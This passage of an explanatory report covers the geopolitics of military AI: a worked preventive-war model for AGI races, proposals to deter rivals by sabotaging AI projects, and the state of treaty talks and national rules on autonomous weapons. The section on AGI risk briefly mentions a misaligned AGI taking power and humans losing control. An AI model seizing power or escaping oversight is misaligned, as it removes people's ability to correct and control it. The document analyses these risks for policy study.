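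If D waits, R can hand over everything in the present, which is worth 1. R can also promise D a share of the future, but R will keep the promise only if fighting later would not pay better. Fighting later would give R (1 – p2)W – cR. The most D can count on is whatever remains of W after R has taken that much, which is p2W + cR. The best peace that D can trust is therefore worth:

1 + p2W + cR

D attacks if the first amount is larger than the second. Moving the terms in W to the left and everything else to the right gives:

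W(p1 – p2) > (1 – p1) + cD + cR

The left side is what D loses in the future by letting R grow stronger. The right side is the most R can offer in return by giving up the present prize, plus the costs both sides avoid by not fighting.

| Assumptions | Left side | Right side | Does D attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| W = 4, p1 = 0.6, p2 = 0.2, both costs 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.4 | Yes |
| The same, but p2 = 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.4 | No |
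| As in the first row, but cD = 5, as in a nuclear war | 1.6 | 5.9 | No |

In the first row, war is worth 2.5 to D and the best peace only 2.3, so no offer from R can prevent the attack, even if D's leaders are neither aggressive nor foolish. In the third row, the loss of several cities outweighs anything D could gain, which is a simple version of Fearon's nuclear argument.

The model also helps separate Kreps's argument from Brundage's. With the costs in the first row, D attacks if it thinks p2 is below 0.25. Suppose its leaders are unsure how strong R will be and think p2 is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5. Their average estimate is 0.3, so they don't attack. Uncertainty alone therefore doesn't cause this war, but it becomes dangerous if leaders plan for the worst case, as Kreps and Jervis expect them to. More openness would then help if their fear was exaggerated, but if p2 really is 0.2,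 better information would only confirm the case for attacking.

Speed matters because it determines how far power shifts between negotiations. If D's chances fell by 5 percentage points at a time instead of 40, the left side would be 0.2 at each step, and R could keep the peace by making new concessions. A sprint to AGI could cause the whole drop between one negotiation and the next. On this point the model supports Brundage's view, since a slower change in power is easier to bargain over.

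### Attacks on a false belief

Nobody can measure p2, so leaders must act on an estimate. Mueller argues that the real rate of progress towards AGI matters less for stability than what decision-makers believe about it. If p2 is really 0.3 but D's intelligence service reports 0.2, D starts a war that it would have avoided with an accurate report. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003 largely over weapons programmes that turned out not to exist, and they had far more experience of judging weapons than anyone has of judging AGI. AI can also cause such mistakes, as in the American intelligence analysis that Walker described.

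AI companies have an incentive to exaggerate how powerful AI will be, because investors pay for promises of overwhelming power. Mueller advises a leading state not to oversell AGI's military value while its rival is nervous, but doubts that Washington could counter the industry's claims. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in his newsletter, Import AI (2025), that policymakers need to understand how powerful AI may become, but that convincing them may make them more willing to go to war over it.

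Researchers disagree widely on how likely such a war is. Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash, who set out a framework of risk factors in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, consider it unlikely. Weisiger argues that leaders would start one only if they badly misjudged AGI, because it would shift power less than enthusiasts claim. His example is Germany's defeat of France in 1940, which depended on a gamble that could have ended with the German army encircled. He writes that an AGI might have found the best gamble, but it would still have been a gamble. Enemies also adapt, and an army can use clever weapons only as fast as its factories replace the ones it loses.

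China may not see the contest as a sprint, and a government that expects to catch up later has less reason to attack. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* expects Beijing to follow American progress closely, but notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that language models will lead to superintelligence. Mueller adds that China might be content to let the Americans get there first, then steal or copy the results and put them to better use. RAND argued in July 2026 that a country that loses the sprint could still pull ahead later if it copes better with AI's failures.

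Past cases are somewhat reassuring about attacks on strong rivals. The United States had a nuclear monopoly for four years and did not use it to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb. In 1969 Moscow considered striking China's nuclear sites but held back. Israel did bomb an Iraqi reactor in 1981, when Iraq had little ability to hit back.

As of late November 2026, no government was publicly known to have attacked another country's AI laboratories to stop it from reaching AGI. This is only weak evidence of safety, because no state has yet appeared close to dominating the others and some kinds of attack would leave no publicly visible signs.

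### Cheaper than war

Mueller lists many ways to attack a rival's AI programme. A state could fire missiles at a data centre, cut off its electricity, corrupt a model, or bribe, threaten or kill the researchers. Most of these cost much less than a war, and the victim may not know whom to blame.

An attack that takes little from the attacker can be worth attempting even if it will probably fail. Suppose attempting to sabotage R's project reduces D's payoff by 0.1. If the sabotage works, D's later chance of winning stays at 0.6 instead of falling to 0.2. Assuming each state's share of the future follows its strength, D gains 4 × 0.4 = 1.6. The attempt is then worth making if it has more than about a 6 percent chance of success. If it also carries a 5 percent risk of a war that would reduce D's payoff by 5, the required chance rises to about 22 percent. Nuclear weapons make sabotage less attractive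 in this example, but they deter it much less strongly than they deter invasion.

Mueller proposes to discourage such attacks as states discourage others, by protecting the targets, threatening to punish the attacker, and giving the rival reasons to prefer peace. But defenders have a great deal to protect, and a single gap may be enough for an attack to succeed. Punishment requires knowing who attacked. Reassurance takes time, because a rival will remember every action that fits its suspicions. The methods can also undermine each other, since sharing technology to calm a rival may help it attack. He recommends starting with measures that threaten nobody, such as spare capacity and better tools for tracing attacks.

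### Deterring a bid for dominance with sabotage

Another proposal is to make states' desire to sabotage each other a source of stability. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, a Pentagon contractor. They argue that no great power would do nothing while a rival built superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, so anyone who tried to use it to dominate the world should expect interference.

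States would begin by spying on rivals' AI projects. They would then turn to covert sabotage, for example by having hackers spoil a training run, then to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally to missiles. The best-defined trigger for this interference is what Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems design their successors without human researchers. States would tell each other in advance what they would do at each stage, keep large data centres away from cities, and later add inspections.

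Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the threat is believable because advanced AI needs enormous data centres that give off too much heat to hide easily underground, most laboratories have poor security, and only a fragile supply chain can make the chips. Nuclear deterrence depends on retaliation, but under MAIM the saboteur acts before the rival succeeds, so it works even if the victim never learns who did it.

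In a RAND commentary, Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Michael Mazarr argue that a state threatened with sabotage might as well continue its programme, since giving in means losing it for certain and ignoring the threat means losing it only if the sabotage succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat can still push a determined state towards less risky methods, make it spend money on protection and expose its intentions. That seems plausible, but slowing a determined state down provides much less safety than stopping it.

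Other critics doubt that the trigger would work. As Hendrycks and Khoja recount, David Abecassis fears that a recursion could finish within days or weeks, before anyone could respond, and Jason Ross Arnold points out that states can see little of each other's projects. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether one country could gain a decisive lead when the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections a recursion takes months or years. They also say that premature attacks and poor visibility are dangers of a race to superintelligence with or without MAIM.

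This last answer is only partly convincing, because Hendrycks and Khoja also want governments to become more accepting of sabotage, which would make it easier for a government with poor intelligence to justify a mistaken attack. They suggest that a bid for dominance can count as an act of war, and present sabotage as self-defence. But the UN Charter recognises a right of self-defence against an armed attack, which some states extend to an imminent one, and training a model doesn't meet either condition. A campaign to disable another country's power stations over its AI research would probably be the kind of unlawful coercion that counts as misuse.

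The two sides also disagree about how well protected data centres should be. MAIM works best if projects remain vulnerable, so Hendrycks and Khoja warn against hardening them in ways that a rival would consider a drastic escalation. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making America's AI industry more resilient and finding ways to counter an enemy's new AI weapons. The strategy does not aim to win the race or slow it down. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurance. Mueller doubts that the US government could keep the country's AI industry vulnerable even if it wanted to, because the facilities are numerous and belong to many private firms.

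In September 2025 Hendrycks and Khoja likened MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Five months later the United States and Iran were at war, and the fighting had still not ended by late November 2026. This weakens the comparison, because it shows that limited strikes need not settle a conflict, even against a country without nuclear weapons. The war was not a direct test of MAIM, and many other disputes contributed to it, so it doesn't prove that sabotage leads to escalation.

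### If adoption is slow

All these scenarios assume that a lead in AI would quickly become a lead in power. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, dispute this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and changing how organisations work, which is the slowest step. Factories took around four decades to get the full benefit of electricity because owners had to redesign buildings and jobs, not just replace a steam engine. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy too, and they recommend making society more resilient rather than trying to keep the technology from spreading.

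They explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis, so others have to extend the argument to armies. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* comes close. It describes the contest between the United States and China as a "diffusion marathon" rather than a sprint to one invention, which would make finishing first less important. In the preventive-war model, slow adoption spreads the loss of power over many rounds, so the declining state has less reason to attack in any one of them.

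The American military's record in 2026 supports both sides. Adoption was slow, since Project Maven was nine years old by the time of the Iran campaign. But once the system was in place, engineers could connect a new language model to it without building a new weapon or retraining an army from scratch. Slow adoption did not protect the children in Minab, because the military sped up its strikes before it corrected its outdated target records.

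AI-enhanced models were still a tiny share of the drones Ukraine produced in 2024, despite the pressure of an invasion, which fits the view that militaries adopt AI slowly. But a government can misuse AI long before it has transformed its army. A small team can use it to break into a water system or monitor a religious minority. Slow adoption therefore makes a sudden shift in the balance of power less likely, but it also gives states more years to misuse the systems they already have.

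### If AGI itself is the greater danger

Some people worried about AI think the period before AGI is safer than what comes after. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 100 million people or is comparably bad. Besides preventive war, they fear that an AGI with the wrong goals could take power, that a small group could use an obedient AGI to rule everyone else, and that people could gradually hand over control until they could not take it back. They also think a series of smaller disruptions could add up to a collapse, which might begin before AGI.

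Hendrycks and colleagues likewise fear a loss of control, which is partly why they would sabotage an intelligence recursion even if its owner meant no harm. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the usual reason for racing is also a reason not to race. People who favor racing assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and without that advantage there is much less to gain from racing. But the same advantage would give rivals the strongest possible reason to fight. A system that powerful would also be the most dangerous one to lose control of, and the winner's government could use it against democracy at home.

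People have already died in strikes that AI helped to plan, and states have used AI to spy on foreign companies and their own dissidents. The recorded harm is nowhere near 100 million deaths. The worst outcomes from AGI would be far larger, but researchers have to infer them from arguments and small experiments on weaker systems.

Delaying AGI isn't necessarily safer, even if AGI is the greater danger. If each extra year before AGI added half a percentage point to the risk of a great-power war but gave researchers time to cut the risk of an AGI disaster by one point, waiting would be worthwhile. If the numbers were reversed, Kreps would be right to want to hurry. Nobody has reliable figures for either risk, and both also depend on what states do with the extra time.

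### Whether this is the best time for rules

The same years may also offer a chance to agree on limits. Since nobody yet knows who will lead, each government has some reason to accept limits that would protect it if it came second. A country with a decisive advantage would have little reason to give it up. Advanced AI also still depends on large data centres and a few chip suppliers, which Brundage sees as an opportunity for governments to check what others are doing. He notes that past arms-control agreements took years of research and negotiation, so work on a deal for 2030 would have to start well before then.

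Against this, David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can most easily change a technology while it is new, when they know least about the harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, too many people depend on the technology for it to be changed easily. Governments have often waited for a crisis before acting. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis had shown how slowly their messages travelled. Brundage wants governments to act before a crisis this time, but describes little interest in cooperating in either Washington or Beijing.

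Current military uses of AI give diplomats something more concrete to discuss than AGI does. They can examine a school on an old target list, or drone wreckage with no antenna, without first agreeing on when superintelligence will arrive. But the same wars make the armies fighting them less willing to accept limits, as Fedorov's call to field autonomous weapons first and regulate them later shows. Mueller warns against assuming that today's hostility between the United States and China will last, because both countries will probably have new leaders before AGI arrives. He expects AGI no earlier than the 2030s, but if Brundage's date of 2027 is closer, the current leaders will have to negotiate.

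## What have states agreed to so far?

No treaty deals specifically with military AI. States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, and in November 2026 they gave themselves two more years to write an instrument that may or may not be binding. Only declarations and UN resolutions address most other military uses of AI, and the United States, China and Russia rarely back the same one.

### The law that already applies

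International humanitarian law's rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions apply to an attack with an autonomous drone just as they do to one with a rifle. Even Russia, the strongest opponent of a new treaty, accepts that this law applies fully to weapons that use AI. But states have not agreed on a protocol with prohibitions and restrictions written for autonomous weapons, according to Anews.

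Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops, buys or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. For an autonomous drone, reviewers would need to know what the drone is meant to hit, how often it hit something else in tests, and how tightly its operators can limit the search area. They might approve it for use against warships at sea but not in towns.

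More than 170 states have joined the protocol, including China, Russia, Britain and France. The United States, India, Israel and Turkey have not, although the American military reviews new weapons under its own policy. Each state does its own reviews and doesn't have to publish them, so outsiders usually can't tell how thorough a review was or whether it took place.

Software also makes it hard to tell when a weapon is new. If engineers retrain a drone's recognition model every month, reviewing the January version reveals little about the June one. In September 2026 the American and French delegations in Geneva both listed the review of modified systems among questions that still needed work.

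### Twelve years of talks in Geneva

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a framework to which states add protocols on particular weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. ICRC (2026) presents the laser protocol as a model, because states banned those weapons before armies used them widely. But states adopted that protocol in 1995, and they have added none since 2003, when they adopted one on explosives left behind after a war. Agreement is difficult because the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can stop a proposal.

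Parties began informal meetings on autonomous weapons in 2014, and a group of governmental experts took over in 2017. In 2019 the parties affirmed eleven guiding principles, including that people remain responsible for decisions to use these weapons. RSIS's *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), from a school of international studies in Singapore, notes considerable criticism of how little the group had produced in a decade.

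In 2023 the parties gave the group of experts a more concrete task, which was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" by consensus, without deciding in advance whether the instrument would be binding (United Nations, 2025). The group met for 30 days over the next three years and worked from a draft that its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept revising.

Support for turning the draft into a treaty kept growing. In August 2026 the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, including 66 parties to the convention. By September Human Rights Watch counted 76, including 70 parties to the convention. Those 70 made up 55 percent of the membership, which would have been enough to win an ordinary majority vote.

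### The experts' report of September 2026

The group adopted its non-binding final report by consensus in the early hours of 5 September. The official date is 4 September, because In den Bosch had asked delegates to "stop the clock" while they finished. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the report as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

The group's definition of an autonomous weapon depends on what a system can do. According to a United Nations transcript of the last day, the chair explained that a system counts if it can select and engage targets by itself, regardless of its designers' intent or its main function. The group considered but did not adopt definitions based on purpose. A capability test easily covers loitering munitions that can switch between attacks a person authorises and attacks they carry out alone.

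The chair also explained the phrase "specific group of targets". It means a group picked by the people planning or carrying out the attack, such as one particular formation of tanks. If they just tell the weapon to look for tanks, the weapon chooses among them and counts as autonomous. The drone that Ukrainian investigators say searched for propane tanks in Zaporizhzhia would count by this test, but a Bumblebee whose pilot has marked a building apparently would not. RSIS offers the American LUCAS, a one-way attack drone used against Iran, as evidence that the problem is no longer theoretical, but LUCAS also seems not to count if it only navigates to a target that someone has already chosen.

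Decision-support software such as Maven or Lavender falls outside the definition, because a person formally approves each strike. The longest-running negotiation on military AI therefore doesn't cover the systems used in most of the AI-assisted strikes on public record.

On human control, the July draft had been fairly specific. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) lists what it asked for:

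- a responsible chain of command, so that a person can assess whether an attack would be lawful;
- limits on scale, type of target, duration, area and number of attacks;
- assurance that only a person can change the weapon's targets or mission;
- a way to deactivate the weapon or make it harmless.

The final report still requires control and human judgment for compliance with the law, and still contains measures for exercising them. But Panama's delegate regretted the loss of some of the practical guidance, and France's delegate said that limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission were among the points that needed more work.

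Delegates argued over word order. The draft used the phrase "human judgement and control", and Human Rights Watch wanted "human" to apply to both nouns. The new phrase is "control and human judgment", which taken alone might let a machine exercise the control. According to another United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the old wording but accepted the new one because the text makes clear that people exercise the control. Italy understood that people could exercise it directly or indirectly.

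Turkey put a much looser reading on the record, in which the phrase creates no standard beyond existing law and doesn't require constant, direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. A commander who set the area, hours and type of target before launch and then lost contact with the drone might satisfy that reading. The 128 parties that agreed on the phrase still disagree about how much it requires a person to do.

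### What came out on the last day

The draft had lost some of its strictest limits before the final session. ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called the July version a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations but objected that it did not ban autonomous weapons that target people. The July version also no longer limited autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, as the December 2025 text had. That limit would have ruled out sending a drone to select propane tanks at a gas station as targets, since a gas station can be a lawful target only because of how an army uses it.

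Further cuts followed on the last day. According to a Washington Post investigation summarised in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the document after the UN switched off its cameras and asked observers to leave. The American and Russian delegations each brought about ten legal experts, nearly double the number many other countries had. The table combines the Post's findings with those of Human Rights Watch.

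| Removed from the draft | What the words would have added |
|---|---|
| Design and development | Limits on building a weapon as well as on using it |
| Predictability and reliability | A need for evidence that the weapon behaves as expected |
| Traceability and explainability | A way for investigators to reconstruct why it struck |
| Ethical considerations | Objections that go beyond legality, such as whether a machine should decide to kill at all |
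| Human review of targets identified by AI | A check by a person before the strike |
| International law in general | Human rights law, which governs the police, alongside the law of war |

Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*, which also summarizes the Post's article, says the review requirement covered only "certain military targets", so it may never have applied to every strike. The Post relied on documents and three people familiar with the talks, and neither government answered its questions. However, Austria's delegate publicly complained a week later that a few delegations had brought in "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute.

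The idea behind predictability partly survived. At a preparatory meeting for the November conference, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, In den Bosch said that the remaining safeguards rest on a requirement that users can understand a weapon's anticipated effects in different circumstances. This requirement is weaker than the deleted wording. A commander may understand that a drone will hit the wrong vehicle one time in ten, but the deleted wording would also have raised the question of whether that error rate is acceptable.

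The loss of "design and development" also matters because a rule that applies only to use lets a state build and stockpile an autonomous weapon that it could never lawfully fire. The Biological Weapons Convention, by contrast, forbids states to develop biological weapons at all. Additional Protocol I partly fills the gap for autonomous weapons by requiring its parties to review new weapons.

### The Review Conference

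The convention's parties hold a review conference every five years, and the seventh opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that states start negotiating rules on autonomous weapons, and wanted a treaty within a year. In August, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the president of the ICRC had repeated their call for a treaty, warning that the risks had "intensified" (Keaten, *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*). Guterres had originally hoped for a treaty by the end of 2026. According to *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* (Le Poidevin, 2026), In den Bosch told Reuters in March that states would realistically miss that deadline.

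Russia resisted the UN talks from the first day. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Russia's procedural objections forced several formal meetings to be cancelled. Diplomats told the Guardian that the Russian delegation stalled on purpose and acted in bad faith, while the Americans looked for a statement everyone could accept. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of the Guardian's report, adds that Egypt's delegates shouted at the conference president because several non-member states had been excluded from the negotiations.

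Russia was the most obstructive opponent of a treaty, but not the only one. The United States also opposed a commitment to binding rules, as did Israel, according to The News International. The Guardian lists more states that preferred a non-binding agreement, including South Korea, Japan, Turkey, Britain, France and Germany. France had said in September that it could accept a mandate to negotiate, which is compatible with wanting the result to be non-binding.

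China was more open, at least in public. The Guardian counted it among the states that supported a new protocol or were ready to. In September its delegate had backed the "continuous development of rules" within the convention, as long as states decided by consensus. But China may want to ban very little. In a 2022 working paper, it described unacceptable autonomous weapons as ones that, among other things, cannot be stopped once started and strike indiscriminately. Few armies would want such a weapon, and the ban would not cover one that could be switched off.

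Countries agreed at UN talks on Saturday 21 November to "elaborate" an instrument on "killer robots" by consensus over the next two years. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", according to the Swiss broadcaster RTS, cited in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The expert group will draft the instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol, according to Anews.

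This goes further than the 2023 mandate, which covered only elements of an instrument. But every party can still veto any sentence or the legal form, so Russia or the United States can refuse in 2028 what it refused in 2026. The seven countries' plan would have had the same weakness, because the consensus rule would have applied to it too. Its advantage was that an objector would have had to block a nearly finished treaty in public within a year.

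Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said the way to a binding instrument was "still open". She was disappointed that the procedural disputes had left no time to review how well states follow the convention's existing rules. The ICRC said states had missed an opportunity. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report, quotes Stop Killer Robots on a "watered-down mandate", which Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, attributed to technology "moving faster than diplomacy".

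Campaigners and the United States also disagree about how much time the work needs. In September the American delegation asked for a multi-year mandate, more sessions each year and subgroups for legal and technical questions. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* (2026), also based on the Guardian, reports that Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch rejected an American proposal to take five years and said that states can agree a treaty in 15 months. States have done so when they wanted to. Over the last three years, the talks have produced a definition and a contested phrase about control, which suggests that lack of time was not the main obstacle.

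### The case for leaving the law as it is

Opponents of a treaty have better arguments than campaigners usually admit. General rules, such as the 1977 ban on indiscriminate attacks, also cover weapons that nobody had imagined at the time. A treaty on one kind of weapon has to define it, and the definition may leave out later designs or include a ship's missile defences by mistake. The American delegation said that the search for a definition that was neither too broad nor too narrow had delayed agreement for years.

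Strict rules could also lead to more deaths. If software can one day distinguish an ambulance from an armoured car more reliably than a frightened soldier can, requiring a person to approve every strike would kill some of the people the rule was meant to protect. Russia claims that autonomous weapons can significantly reduce the harm that international humanitarian law exists to prevent, and wants to let each state decide how people control them. The Lieber Institute reports that American officials reject fixed thresholds for human control because these could constrain military operations.

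Turkey, which never joined Additional Protocol I, objects to the word "must" in a Geneva text because it could turn that treaty's duties into obligations for all states. India warns against stigmatising a technology with peaceful uses and says that states face different "security realities", presumably referring to its own borders with Pakistan and China.

Supporters of a treaty reply that the existing rules bind states and individuals, not machines, and may leave nobody accountable when a weapon picks the wrong target. Austria fears a "myriad of national approaches" if every government interprets those rules for itself. The ICRC adds in an advocacy paper that the most technologically advanced wars of recent years have brought civilians widespread devastation rather than better protection. However, people aimed most of the weapons used in those wars, which weakens the ICRC's point.

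Supporters and opponents of a new treaty disagree mainly over whether civilians die because the law has gaps or because armies break it. The strongest cases so far favour the opponents. Existing law already required American planners to do everything feasible to verify that the school in Minab was a military target, and it forbids an officer to approve a name on Lavender's list without a real check. A commander who ignores those duties might ignore a new treaty as well.

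But specific rules are easier to apply and enforce than general ones. A court judging whether civilian harm was "excessive" has to reconstruct what a commander knew and weigh lives against a military gain. It can judge whether an army broke a ban on drones that search for people mainly by finding out how the drone was set up.

The September cuts are also hard to reconcile with the claim that existing law is enough. If the law already requires a commander to know what a weapon will do, the words "predictable" and "reliable" would have added little, and there was no need to spend 15 hours editing them out. Cutting "explainable" is easier to justify. Engineers often can't say why a large image-recognition model reached a particular result, so a strict reading of the word could exclude nearly all such models, however accurate.

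### Votes in the General Assembly

No state has a veto in the UN General Assembly, but its resolutions on these subjects are only recommendations. In December 2024 it adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3 (Russia, Belarus and North Korea), with 15 abstentions. The resolution led to consultations in New York in May 2025, which were open to states outside the convention. CIVICUS Lens' *Killer robots* reports that delegates there also discussed ethics and human rights, which the Geneva talks had mostly left aside.

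By November 2025 the United States had joined the opponents. The Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved that year's resolution by 156 votes to 5, with the United States and Russia both voting against it. The committee approved another resolution in October 2026, and the ICRC counts 163 states that support its call to negotiate an instrument.

That is more than twice the 76 states that Human Rights Watch counted in September. The numbers differ partly because many UN members never joined the convention, and partly because the two groups of states endorsed different things. A government can vote for a resolution that favours negotiating some kind of instrument and still prefer a non-binding one in the Geneva talks.

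The Assembly has also taken up military AI beyond autonomous weapons. In December 2024 it adopted its first resolution on this by 159 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea against. A second resolution a year later led to a three-day meeting in Geneva in June 2026. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, reports that delegates discussed targeting systems such as Maven, and that their ideas ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. They agreed on little except further consultations. Russia adamantly opposed binding measures, and the United States did not attend.

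States are more evenly divided over AI in nuclear command. In November 2025, about 115 states supported a First Committee resolution on its risks, but 44 abstained, and the United States and Russia were among the few that voted against it. Most nuclear-armed states say that people will keep control of nuclear weapons, but they are much less willing to let the General Assembly direct how they do so.

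### Summits and declarations

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on responsible military AI, called REAIM, which avoids the consensus rule by letting each state decide whether to sign. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, describes the decline in support. China endorsed the declaration at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. More than 60 countries, including the United States, signed the next declaration, in Seoul in 2024, which included a commitment to human control over decisions on nuclear weapons. China did not sign it.

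At the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 participating countries signed the document, *Pathways to Action*. The United States and China both declined. The document was meant to put the ideas of the first two summits into practice, which may be why it attracted fewer signatures. Governments can easily agree that military AI should be responsible, but they may hesitate to accept a specific way of checking that it is.

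The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. States that endorse it promise, among other things, to carry out legal reviews of weapons, train the people who use them, test systems throughout their service life and be able to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, including Britain, France, Germany and Japan. China and Russia have not. An early version also called for human control over nuclear weapons, but the version other states endorsed left this out.

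The declaration was always voluntary, and it is doubtful that it still has much influence. Its sponsor has since declined to sign the Spanish document and did not attend the UN's June meeting. It also helped remove reliability from the Geneva text, although testing for reliability is among the declaration's main commitments.

### Washington and Beijing

In November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time the two countries had said this together. The commitment takes up one sentence in each government's account of the meeting. It doesn't define control, provide a way to check compliance, or cover the software that warns of an attack.

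The two governments announced a dialogue on AI in September 2026, after Donald Trump had returned to office. During the Geneva conference in November, Trump met Xi again at a summit of Asia-Pacific countries, and the American delegation told the conference that the two leaders had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons. The delegation still refused to support a binding treaty. Talks between the two leaders could achieve a good deal without one, since an agreement between their countries would cover far more military AI than a treaty that excluded them. So far, their only specific public commitment on military AI is the one from Lima.

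### Who is in

| Instrument | What it covers | Binding? | Major powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| International humanitarian law | Every attack in armed conflict | Yes | All, but the United States, India, Israel and Turkey are outside Additional Protocol I |
| Article 36 of Additional Protocol I | Legal review of new weapons | Yes, for its parties | China, Russia, Britain and France are in |
| CCW experts' report, September 2026 | Definition of autonomous weapons, human control and safeguards | No | Adopted by consensus, so none blocked it |
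| CCW mandate, November 2026 | An instrument on autonomous weapons within two years | Legal force of the instrument left open | Adopted by consensus, so none blocked it |
| General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons | Calls for rules | No | Russia voted against in 2024, Russia and the United States in 2025 |
| General Assembly resolution on military AI, 2024 | Risks and opportunities of military AI | No | Russia voted against |
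| First Committee resolution on AI in nuclear command, 2025 | Risks of AI in nuclear command systems | No | The United States and Russia voted against |
| REAIM *Pathways to Action*, 2026 | Responsible military use of AI | No | The United States and China did not sign |
| US-led Political Declaration, 2023 | Reviews, testing, training and the ability to switch systems off | No | The United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan are in, China and Russia are not |
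| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | No | The United States and China |
| US–China dialogue, 2026 | Talks on AI | No | The United States and China |

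## What limits do national rules and AI companies set?

Without a treaty on military AI, most limits come from the rules governments write for their own forces and the terms companies set when they sell software to governments. The United States has published the most detailed national rules. It has also spent much of 2026 in court with Anthropic over whether a supplier may add its own conditions.

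### What the American directive requires

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It requires designers to ensure that a weapon's commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The think tank CNAS (2023) notes that the Pentagon kept this phrase from 2012 and has made it central to its position at the UN. The Arms Control Association points out that neither version defines "appropriate levels".

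A drone that searches a valley for missile launchers, for example, needs approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before formal development begins. A similar group of three officials must approve it again before troops receive it. Engineers have to test it in realistic conditions against an enemy trying to fool it. In combat, the drone must stay within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or ask an operator what to do.

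The directive does not require a person to see the launcher before the drone hits it. It makes a senior official responsible for setting minimum reliability thresholds but contains no figures. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for urgent military need, but not the legal review.

The directive requires officials to review a weapon again if engineers change its algorithms, targets or setting so much that it falls outside its earlier approval. But a series of small updates might never trigger a new review, even if together they changed the weapon a great deal.

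Some weapons don't need the senior review. These include supervised systems that shoot down missiles aimed at a base or a crewed ship, and drones that only steer into a target their pilot has marked. The directive doesn't apply to cyber weapons or to systems that aren't weapons, which seems to leave out planning software such as Maven. It also doesn't bind the police or the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad, according to Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*. Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that the directive allows sales to other countries, after which the United States would no longer have exclusive control over the weapons.

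### New orders in 2026

In an AI strategy issued in January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the armed forces to adopt AI much faster and gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services.

In April the military revised its targeting doctrine without publishing it. Bloomberg saw the text and described it in *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, carried by NDTV. In a new chapter on the future, the planners envision "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and suggest that the speed of war may require "completely autonomous systems". They also warn against relying too much on AI. A Pentagon official replied that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", which may be true today, but the planners evidently expect that to change.

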